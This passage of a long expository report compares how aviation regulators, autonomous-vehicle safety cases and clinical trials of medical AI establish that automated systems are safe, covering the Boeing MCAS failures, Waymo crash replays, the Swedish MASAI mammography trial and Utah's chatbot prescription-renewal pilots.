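Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It made four assumptions about what pilots would do, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the problem and counter it with the normal controls, and that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim the plane to relieve the force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized.

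On that basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major". This rating allowed one failure in 100,000 hours instead of one in a billion, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake, to warn that the plane may stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to solve, the airline pilots had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first.

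Boeing's assumptions had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane. The captain cut power to the motor that moves the tail, switched it back on, cut it again when the problem returned, and flew on to the destination. The Ethiopian crew also seems to have cut the power, but the plane was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls, and the flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on. Three flights are a small sample, but they show that Boeing could not count on every trained crew to respond in time.

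Why didn't the FAA catch this? It asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to find out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes several failures that made one another worse:

- MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed turns. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not consistently update the safety documents.
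- No document assessed MCAS as a whole. Its safety analysis was scattered across papers about other systems.
- The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.
- Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA officials who decided on training did not fully know about it.
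- The MAX was legally a variant of a plane from 1967. The FAA's rules called for a new assessment only of the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected, without an analysis of how everything worked together.

The panel concluded that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex plane safe, because the rules can't anticipate every interaction.

The repairs to the plane were simple. The FAA's (2021) review of the redesign listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Air101 (2019) reported the sensor change while the work was under way. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, with new training for pilots.

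Repairing the method is harder. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop proper tools for checking assumptions about pilots, and Congress ordered clearer documentation of pilots' response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognize a warning and to consider what happens if they don't. But it regards the probability of pilot error as too hard to calculate. If the warnings seem recognizable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may still treat the correct response as certain.

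Over the five years before the panel reported, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Nearly all of those airliners had gone through reviews of this kind, so the MAX does not prove that design review is useless. But the MAX crashes show that precise calculations offer little protection if someone has put the hazard in the wrong category, and that the riskiest assumptions may be about people.

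### Automatic landing had a record to go on

Automatic landing won acceptance more slowly. British government researchers started work on it in the 1940s, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, at Heathrow. Airlines first used it in weather clear enough for the pilots to see the runway and take over. Regulators lowered the visibility limits step by step as experience grew.

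Every landing also produced a measurement, whether or not anything went wrong. If a system's distances from the runway's centerline follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 meters, it would miss by more than 10 meters about once in 1.7 million landings. Engineers can estimate the standard deviation from a few hundred landings and use it to estimate how often very rare misses would happen, without waiting for one.

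This works only if the bell curve also holds for extreme misses. Physical quantities such as distance often vary smoothly enough to make that plausible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often doesn't, because it can work perfectly until it receives one unusual combination of inputs. Measurements of touchdown points are therefore better evidence about the effect of wind on a landing than about a hidden programming error, and automatic landing systems still have to pass the usual review of faults and software. If a plane's approval covers landing in dense fog, the FAA usually expects that review to treat fog as certain, even though it is rare.

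MCAS could not build a record like this. It was meant to act only in conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, so thousands of uneventful flights provided almost no evidence of what it would do after a sensor failed.

### Machine learning and flying with one pilot

Machine learning makes software assurance even harder. Under DO-178, engineers must trace each part of a program back to a requirement. A neural network's behavior comes from numbers set during training, often millions of them, and nobody can trace a given number to a specific requirement.

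The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal for AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and took comments into February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favors starting with uses where failure would do little harm. Both agencies are extending assurance to cover things such as the choice of training data, but neither has solved the problem identified in 1993, that testing cannot feasibly run long enough to demonstrate the very low failure rates required of critical software.

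Aviation regulators have been just as cautious about removing a pilot. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and perhaps later having only one pilot on board. In June 2025, EASA published a study of the first idea, which found that with today's cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot on duty might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, no colleague would be there to catch mistakes, and a pilot who has just woken up needs time to become fully alert. EASA turned to smarter cockpits that might solve these problems. In the United States, airline flights must have at least two pilots.

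Under the FAA's method, the second pilot is a backup. If a pilot flying alone collapses, that is a single failure, and the automation has to keep the plane safe until help arrives. The excellent record of two-pilot flights can't show that the automation would do this, for the same reason that supervised driving can't show how a car would perform without its driver.

### Safety cases for cars

Cars have no equivalent of the FAA's scale with its agreed limits. The California DMV acknowledges that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving, so it asks each company to make its own argument in a safety case.

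A safety case has three basic elements: a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A full one contains hundreds of smaller claims, each supporting a larger one. One invented fragment might look like this:

- Claim: on streets lined with parked cars, the automated car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 meters ahead.
- Argument: the car drives at no more than 20 mph on such streets, starts braking within half a second, and can then stop in less than 12 meters.
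- Evidence: driving logs that show its speed beside parked cars, measurements of its braking delay, and brake tests on a track.

At 20 mph, a car travels 4.5 meters in half a second. If it then slows by 7 meters per second every second, it needs another 5.7 meters to stop, for a total of 10.2 meters. The claim therefore seems to hold. A good reviewer would then change the assumptions.

| Speed | Road | Delay before braking | Stopping distance |
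|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Dry | 0.5 seconds | 10.2 meters |
| 20 mph | Wet, with weaker braking | 0.5 seconds | 14.5 meters |
| 15 mph | Wet, with weaker braking | 0.5 seconds | 9.0 meters |
| 20 mph | Dry | 1 second | 14.7 meters |

The claim fails in the rain unless the car slows to about 15 mph. It also fails on a dry road whenever the car takes a full second to react. The company therefore has to show how often that happens, perhaps with separate figures for children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing. A reviewer can use the fragment to identify which facts the car's safety depends on, though it doesn't prove that the car is safe.

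The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, and it calls for an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no technology. Under the standard, companies should also keep checking their claims after release. In the invented fragment, the company would keep measuring the braking delay and would have to revise its case if the delay grew.

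In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo divides hazards into three groups based on whether they come from the car's hardware and software, the way it drives, or the running of the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. A 2025 paper from the company adds twelve criteria for deciding whether a new release is ready. No single result, such as a low predicted crash rate, is enough. The framework is sensible, but Waymo hasn't published the complete safety case, so outsiders can judge the kinds of evidence it considers but not whether that evidence is good enough.

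### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation lets a company test its software in situations too dangerous or rare to test on the road. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one vehicle in each crash with a simulated Waymo car and ran the crash again.

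When the Waymo car replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind, were unchanged.

The 52 successes are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because many of these drivers were speeding, had run a red light or had drifted out of their lane, and a car that obeys the law avoids such a crash by not causing it. The 39 cases in which someone else made the mistake are a better test of skill. A later Waymo study compared the company's software with a model of an attentive human driver in a small set of such cases. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model avoided 62.5%, so an alert person would have prevented many of them too.

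The results of these replays depend on the simulator, a weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified in simulated testing generally. The researchers had to infer speeds and positions from police records and physical evidence, and decide how the other driver would have behaved. Waymo also ran the test on its own software.

An even bigger problem is that all 72 crashes are ones that people had. A driverless car might stop in a freeway lane or drive into a construction zone, and we couldn't learn how often from any collection of human crashes. Replays are good evidence that a system avoids familiar human mistakes, but a safety case needs other evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make.

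### What California asks for

California made the safety case a legal duty in April 2026, in the same set of rules that ended disengagement reports. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an applicant for a commercial permit has to describe its safety case and the supporting evidence in five areas:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part breaks;
- safety of the intended function, or what happens when every part works but the car misjudges the situation;
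- the safety of its artificial intelligence;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety.

A passenger car needs 50,000 test miles in each of two phases, first with a driver and then without one, and those miles must cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles in each phase. A company that wants to change the conditions its permit covers must update its safety case and, for passenger vehicles, drive another 25,000 test miles.

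A test of 50,000 miles is too short to measure a crash rate, but it is long enough to check many of the assumptions in a safety case. Over that distance on city streets, a car would pass parked cars and brake for other road users many thousands of times, enough to find out whether its braking delay is usually half a second. Test miles and safety cases therefore work better together than either does alone.

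The review is the weak point. The California DMV asks for a description of the case, not all of the evidence, which it says may be "highly technical and voluminous". It can request more information and consult outside experts, but the rules don't require it to do either, and they don't specify how strong the evidence must be. By contrast, an FAA engineer who doubts a manufacturer's figures can at least compare them with an agreed limit.

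### Who checks the argument

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them already know which conclusion they are expected to reach. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a car is unlikely to conclude that the car is unsafe, and even honest engineers tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who ran the experiment with 27 programs, made this argument in 2011. She thinks safety analysts should try to show that a system is dangerous, because they are then more likely to find its dangers.

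In 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a recent safety case, which had missed the hazard that destroyed it. In 2009 a public review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork to justify that belief.

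Defenders of safety cases reply that a reviewer with no stake in the result should look for missing hazards, question each assumption and be able to reject the case. The same bias can affect any evidence a company prepares about itself, and a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. In Boeing's case, the assumption that pilots would respond immediately was written down, so a skeptical reviewer could have asked for a simulator test with all the alarms on.

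But a reviewer can be independent in name only. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had approved the work without checking it properly. Boeing's own employees approved parts of its design on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers separate their safety staff from their designers and give the safety staff authority to influence the design. It also recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers, and that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA be able to speak to those engineers without fear of punishment.

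By that standard, an audit by an outside firm that the car company chooses and pays is useful but not enough. A reviewer who can see the full evidence, run new tests and refuse approval would give the public much stronger reason for trust. The regulator should also publish the main claims and the measurements that would prove them wrong. If a company says that its cars react within half a second, or that a stuck car will clear the lane within two minutes, data from the first months on the road will show whether that is true, long before there are enough crashes to compare with the human rate.

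## Clinical trials of medical AI

Medical researchers can compare a machine with people more directly than road safety researchers can. They can randomly assign patients to the new method or the usual care, then compare the outcomes. Taxi companies don't assign passengers this way, so the human benchmark for driving has to come from police records, which need corrections.

### What a lottery adds

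If doctors choose when to use an AI program, they might use it for difficult cases, which would make it look worse than it is, or for easy ones, which would make it look better. Statisticians can adjust for a patient's age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch. Random assignment makes the groups treated with and without the program alike on average in every respect, recorded or not. The confidence interval allows for differences that arise by chance.

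In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose whether to use the software on each scan, rather than having it randomly assigned. They found about 18% more cancers per 1,000 women when they used it. The effect is probably real, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for the radiologists' choices.

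Researchers also normally register in advance which outcome they will judge a trial by. A program that has no effect still has about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes. If a company could pick the outcome afterwards, it could often advertise a benefit that its program doesn't have.

Many medical AI programs are meant to save doctors' time without making care worse. Researchers test them with non-inferiority trials, which must rule out any worsening beyond a margin fixed in advance. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a trial with only 20 patients would miss most real differences.

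### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best example is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The trial tested whether software could identify which scans need a second reader.

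In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer assigned each woman to a group after the X-ray, so neither she nor the person taking the images could influence the choice. The trial excluded nobody on medical grounds, and only 0.2% of the first 80,160 women opted out. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

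In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the scan without them. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

The researchers also set a safety limit. They expected ordinary screening to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had been only 3. After 80,000 women had been screened, the AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

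*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. The false alarms and interval cancers below are calculated from the published figures.

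| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (called back, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group's detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%). Radiologists in that group found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings.

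A radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the program flagged 490 scans as extremely high risk, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the scan was an obvious false alarm. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and overruled the program on the other 301. If the program had decided alone, false alarms in the group could have risen from 617 to about 900.

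At the low end of the scale, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored between 1 and 7. MASAI tested only supervised automation, so its results can't show whether the software should clear such scans by itself, even though a radiologist has to read about 5,000 of them to find one cancer.

### Working through the margin

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them hurts patients without helping them. Interval cancers are a better test of screening because they tend to be more dangerous and because radiologists missed some of them. MASAI's researchers therefore chose the interval cancer rate as their main outcome, and decided in advance that the AI method would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than ordinary screening.

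Ordinary screening led to 93 interval cancers, or 1.76 per 1,000 women. A rate 20% higher would be 2.11 per 1,000, or about 112 cancers in the AI group. The actual number was 82, which puts the AI group's rate at 0.88 times the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is approximately

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18.

The upper end, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the AI method passed. The upper end would have to be below 1 to show that the AI method was better than ordinary screening. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly notes that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

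The AI method passed narrowly. By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above 1.20. If the AI method had been exactly as good as two radiologists, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing that it was within the margin, so a failure would have been weak evidence that the method was worse.

We can't use statistics to decide whether 20% was the right margin. At that limit, the AI group would have had about 19 more interval cancers and 48,000 fewer readings, or one extra cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Lång and colleagues say they weighed workload against interval cancers when they set the margin. Someone else might weigh them differently, but at least the researchers published the margin before they knew which group it would favor.

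Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance may explain some of the gap, but otherwise the comparison group has either cancers that nobody has found yet or fewer diagnoses of harmless ones. Many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors, which suggests that AI helped find dangerous cancers early. But the number of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, was also higher in the AI group, at 68 compared with 45, and some of those might never have caused harm. The next rounds of screening should show how many cancers remained unfound in the comparison group.

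The trial used one program, one brand of X-ray machine and one group of mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results. The trial also hasn't shown that fewer women die.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

A few programs work without a doctor. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized its first such program, IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness.

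In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a program for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, and the company locked it against changes before the study. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed the patients' eyes, and the program gave a result. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images, which graders at a center in Wisconsin used to decide who actually had more than mild disease. The study didn't need to randomize patients because every patient had both tests.

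| | Threshold set in advance | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom it flagged) | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease, including all 16 with its most advanced form. The best estimate of its sensitivity met the 85% threshold, but the confidence interval extended below it. IDx-DR would therefore have failed under MASAI's stricter rule, which requires the whole interval to meet the threshold. The study did rule out the lower performance that its designers had defined as inferior.

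Whether 85% was good enough depends partly on how well eye doctors do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye doctors, examining patients directly, caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes also have the recommended eye exams. Among 100 people with the eye disease, a program that caught 87% of cases and checked everyone during an ordinary clinic visit would find 87, while a specialist who never missed a case but saw only half of them would find 50.

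A later randomized trial, ACCESS, tested whether such a program gets more people screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the program raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%.

The FDA also cleared EyeArt in 2020, and later AEYE-DS, which usually needs only one photograph of each eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, report on three studies of it in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). In the first, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 91%, and both confidence intervals were entirely above the preset goals of 82% and 87%. Even so, about 40% of the people it flagged did not have the disease, because only 12% of those tested had it.

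Good accuracy has not led to wide use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for the program's errors and reports that over 1,000 clinics have it. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that autonomous programs were doing less than 0.1% of US screenings several years after the first two approvals. Patients' wariness of medical AI may play a part, but these researchers blame practical problems, such as the eye drops that about a quarter of IDx-DR's patients need before the camera can get a usable picture. The researchers sell a competing product, so they have a reason to stress the faults of rival products.

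### Clearance by similarity

Most medical AI in the United States has not passed a test as demanding as these. A manufacturer can usually get clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For software that reads scans, this often means running it on stored images whose diagnoses are already known. IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so it went through a separate process for new kinds of device. Makers of later eye programs could claim similarity to an earlier one, although the FDA still expects clinical data for this type of product.

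Lin and colleagues reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023 (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Only 53 of the summaries, about 8%, reported a prospective study, which follows patients enrolled for the purpose. Six reported a randomized trial. The true numbers may be higher, because almost half of the summaries did not describe the study design.

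Clearing a device because it is similar to an older one is quick and cheap, and makes sense for a small change to a device that already works well. But the older device may never have helped patients. Lång and colleagues describe earlier software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. One study found that clinics detected more in situ cancers after adopting it, but no matching rise in invasive ones. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs, and the benefits did not justify using it.

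### Language models with doctors and with patients

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software only has to spot something in an image. Language models can discuss a whole case, but trials of open-ended diagnosis and treatment are newer, and many use written cases instead of patients.

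In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions such as which treatment to choose. GPT-4 alone scored about as high as the doctors who used it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to real clinics. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without a program that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the program. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report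 feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care could be hard to detect from patients' reports.

Language models that do well in tests can also do much worse when ordinary people use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group whose members used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

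The models in that study date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, so the 35% may be out of date. The lesson about testing still applies, because newer models also depend on what their users tell them. Image software can lose accuracy outside the laboratory too. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. IDx-DR detected 87% in the clinics, where newly trained staff took the photographs and the graders had better images than the program did.

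### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah waived some of its rules so that a chatbot from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It can then renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days, but not for controlled substances or injections. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) states that the waiver is not an endorsement.

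The company based its case partly on its own study, in which its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). That study was about diagnosing new complaints, so it offers only indirect evidence about renewals.

In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). After that, the company plans to review 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So although Utah had allowed autonomous prescribing, the evidence so far came from supervised use.

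In the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor disagreed, a second one reviewed the case. Counting a case as a success if either doctor approved raised the figure to 97%. This method could only improve the program's score, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

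Slides from the State of Utah report that the doctors agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another. That is a sensible human benchmark, but it measures opinions, and two doctors and a chatbot can all approve a drug that then harms the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if all of the first 250 patients avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. The same arithmetic gives the requirement of 275 million miles without a road death.

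Utah set a stricter test for a second company, Legion, whose system hands patients over to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results of 91% and 97% would both be too low. If doctors agree with one another only about 91% of the time, a human doctor would probably fail the test too.

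The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were approving every renewal at that stage. The American College of Physicians made the more basic objection that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or needs a blood test. A chatbot can ask about symptoms, but neither it nor a doctor who renews a prescription without seeing the patient can notice a problem the patient doesn't mention. Utah could settle much of this by randomly assigning volunteers to the chatbot or to their usual clinic and comparing hospital visits and gaps in treatment.

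Federal law is another complication, since a state can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah has since gone further. In a pilot that began in the fall of 2026, an app from Nolla Health can write first-time prescriptions for acne creams, choosing only from treatments doctors have approved in advance. A doctor checks each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app will prescribe on its own and a doctor will review its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A mistake with acne cream is unlikely to do serious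 harm, which makes it a good place to start but also means that a year without serious harm would be weak evidence about riskier drugs.

### Doctors adapt and software changes

Doctors may work differently once they have an AI program, and MASAI's designers counted on this. They expected low risk scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and high scores to make them look harder. A radiologist might also wrongly trust a low score on a scan that shows a cancer. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harm from this, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software.

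*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strong automation bias can be. The researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI had rated a set of mammograms, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the supposed AI was right, and 45% when it was wrong.

Doctors' skills may also fade when they use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a trial that lasts a year or two could miss it, and the human benchmark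 will get worse as doctors come to depend on the software.

The software changes as well. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the main result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely differed for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening (44.5% and 45.0%). The update therefore seems to improve detection only of cancers that radiologists already catch.

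MASAI's researchers are keeping the mammograms to run later versions of the AI on them. This is an easy way to detect an update that makes the scores worse, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The FDA now lets manufacturers seek advance approval for a list of planned changes and the tests each must pass. Bigger changes need testing on new patients. When the maker of IDx-DR moved its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, it ran another prospective study, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes.

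### How often doctors are wrong

Researchers measure doctors' mistakes in several ways, and the results can differ widely. In breast screening, they can count the cancers that appear after a clear result. By that measure, double reading in Germany found only about 70% to 72% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But some of the other cancers were too small to see at the time of screening or hadn't started growing.

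Researchers can also check whether an interval cancer was visible on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37, or 31%. If the same share applied to MASAI's ordinary screening group, radiologists would have missed 8% of all cancers, compared with 26% if every interval cancer counts as missed. Even 8% may be too high, because someone who knows that a woman developed cancer will look harder than someone reading hundreds of mostly healthy scans a week.

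For other kinds of diagnosis, reviewers search patients' records for mistakes, as in the Swiss hospital study that found errors in 15% of cases. Researchers can also test doctors against a more accurate method, which is how they got the figures of 33%, 34% and 73% for eye doctors.

With figures this far apart, a company could easily choose a human benchmark that its product would beat. A randomized trial avoids this problem because the control group provides the benchmark, so nobody has to agree on what counts as a doctor's error. Clearance by similarity also avoids it, but only because it compares the device with another device instead of with doctors.

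For IDx-DR, the designers set their own minimum sensitivity of 85%, well above what eye doctors had achieved in the three earlier studies. A minimum of 33% would have passed a test that misses two-thirds of the people who need treatment. But under the 85% minimum, a program that caught 80% of cases would have failed, even though it would have done better than the eye doctors in all three studies and could have reached patients who never see an eye doctor.

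## What a single failure shows

Researchers use clinical trials and crash records to draw conclusions from hundreds or thousands of cases, but arguments about driverless cars often rely on a single crash or video. People who know the statistics tend to dismiss these as anecdotes. A single failure can show a lot about the car, though they are mostly right that it shows little about the crash rate.

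### What one crash adds to a long record

One more injury crash would still leave Waymo's cars with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A fourth crash causing serious injury or death would lower the reduction in such crashes from 95% to 93%. A video is even weaker evidence about the crash rate, because people share the strangest few seconds of driving and not the millions of uneventful hours.

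A single failure is enough to show that a system can make a particular mistake. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its car will not enter a lane closed by cones. A million correct responses would support the claim, but one wrong entry would prove it false as stated. The company would then have to find out what triggers the mistake and how often its cars meet those conditions.

The mistake may also be a shared failure, meaning a fault in every copy of the system. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup being towed at an odd angle and hit it. Minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in its whole fleet.

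### One bad driver or 4,000 copies

Suppose a city has 4,000 taxis. Each comes to a freeway lane closed for roadwork once every 20 days, so together they reach a closed lane 200 times a day. In one case, people drive the taxis, and one careless driver enters the closed lane one time in 100 while the others never do. In the other case, the taxis drive themselves, and all 4,000 have a fault that sends them into the closed lane one time in 100.

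| | One careless driver | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis affected | 1 | 4,000 |
| Closures those taxis meet | 1 every 20 days | 200 a day |
| Wrong entries | 1 every 5.5 years | 2 a day |
| Wrong entries after the driver or car in the first one leaves the road | None | Still about 2 a day |

A careless driver's first wrong entry could look exactly the same on video as an automated car's. Firing the driver solves the problem, but taking one automated car off the road does almost nothing to solve it.

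The example makes human drivers look safer than they are, because the other 3,999 would make mistakes too. If human drivers entered one closure in 100 on average, they would also make two wrong entries a day. A shared failure therefore doesn't prove that a fleet is more dangerous than people. Fixing it can also be much easier than retraining 4,000 people, because one good software update repairs every car.

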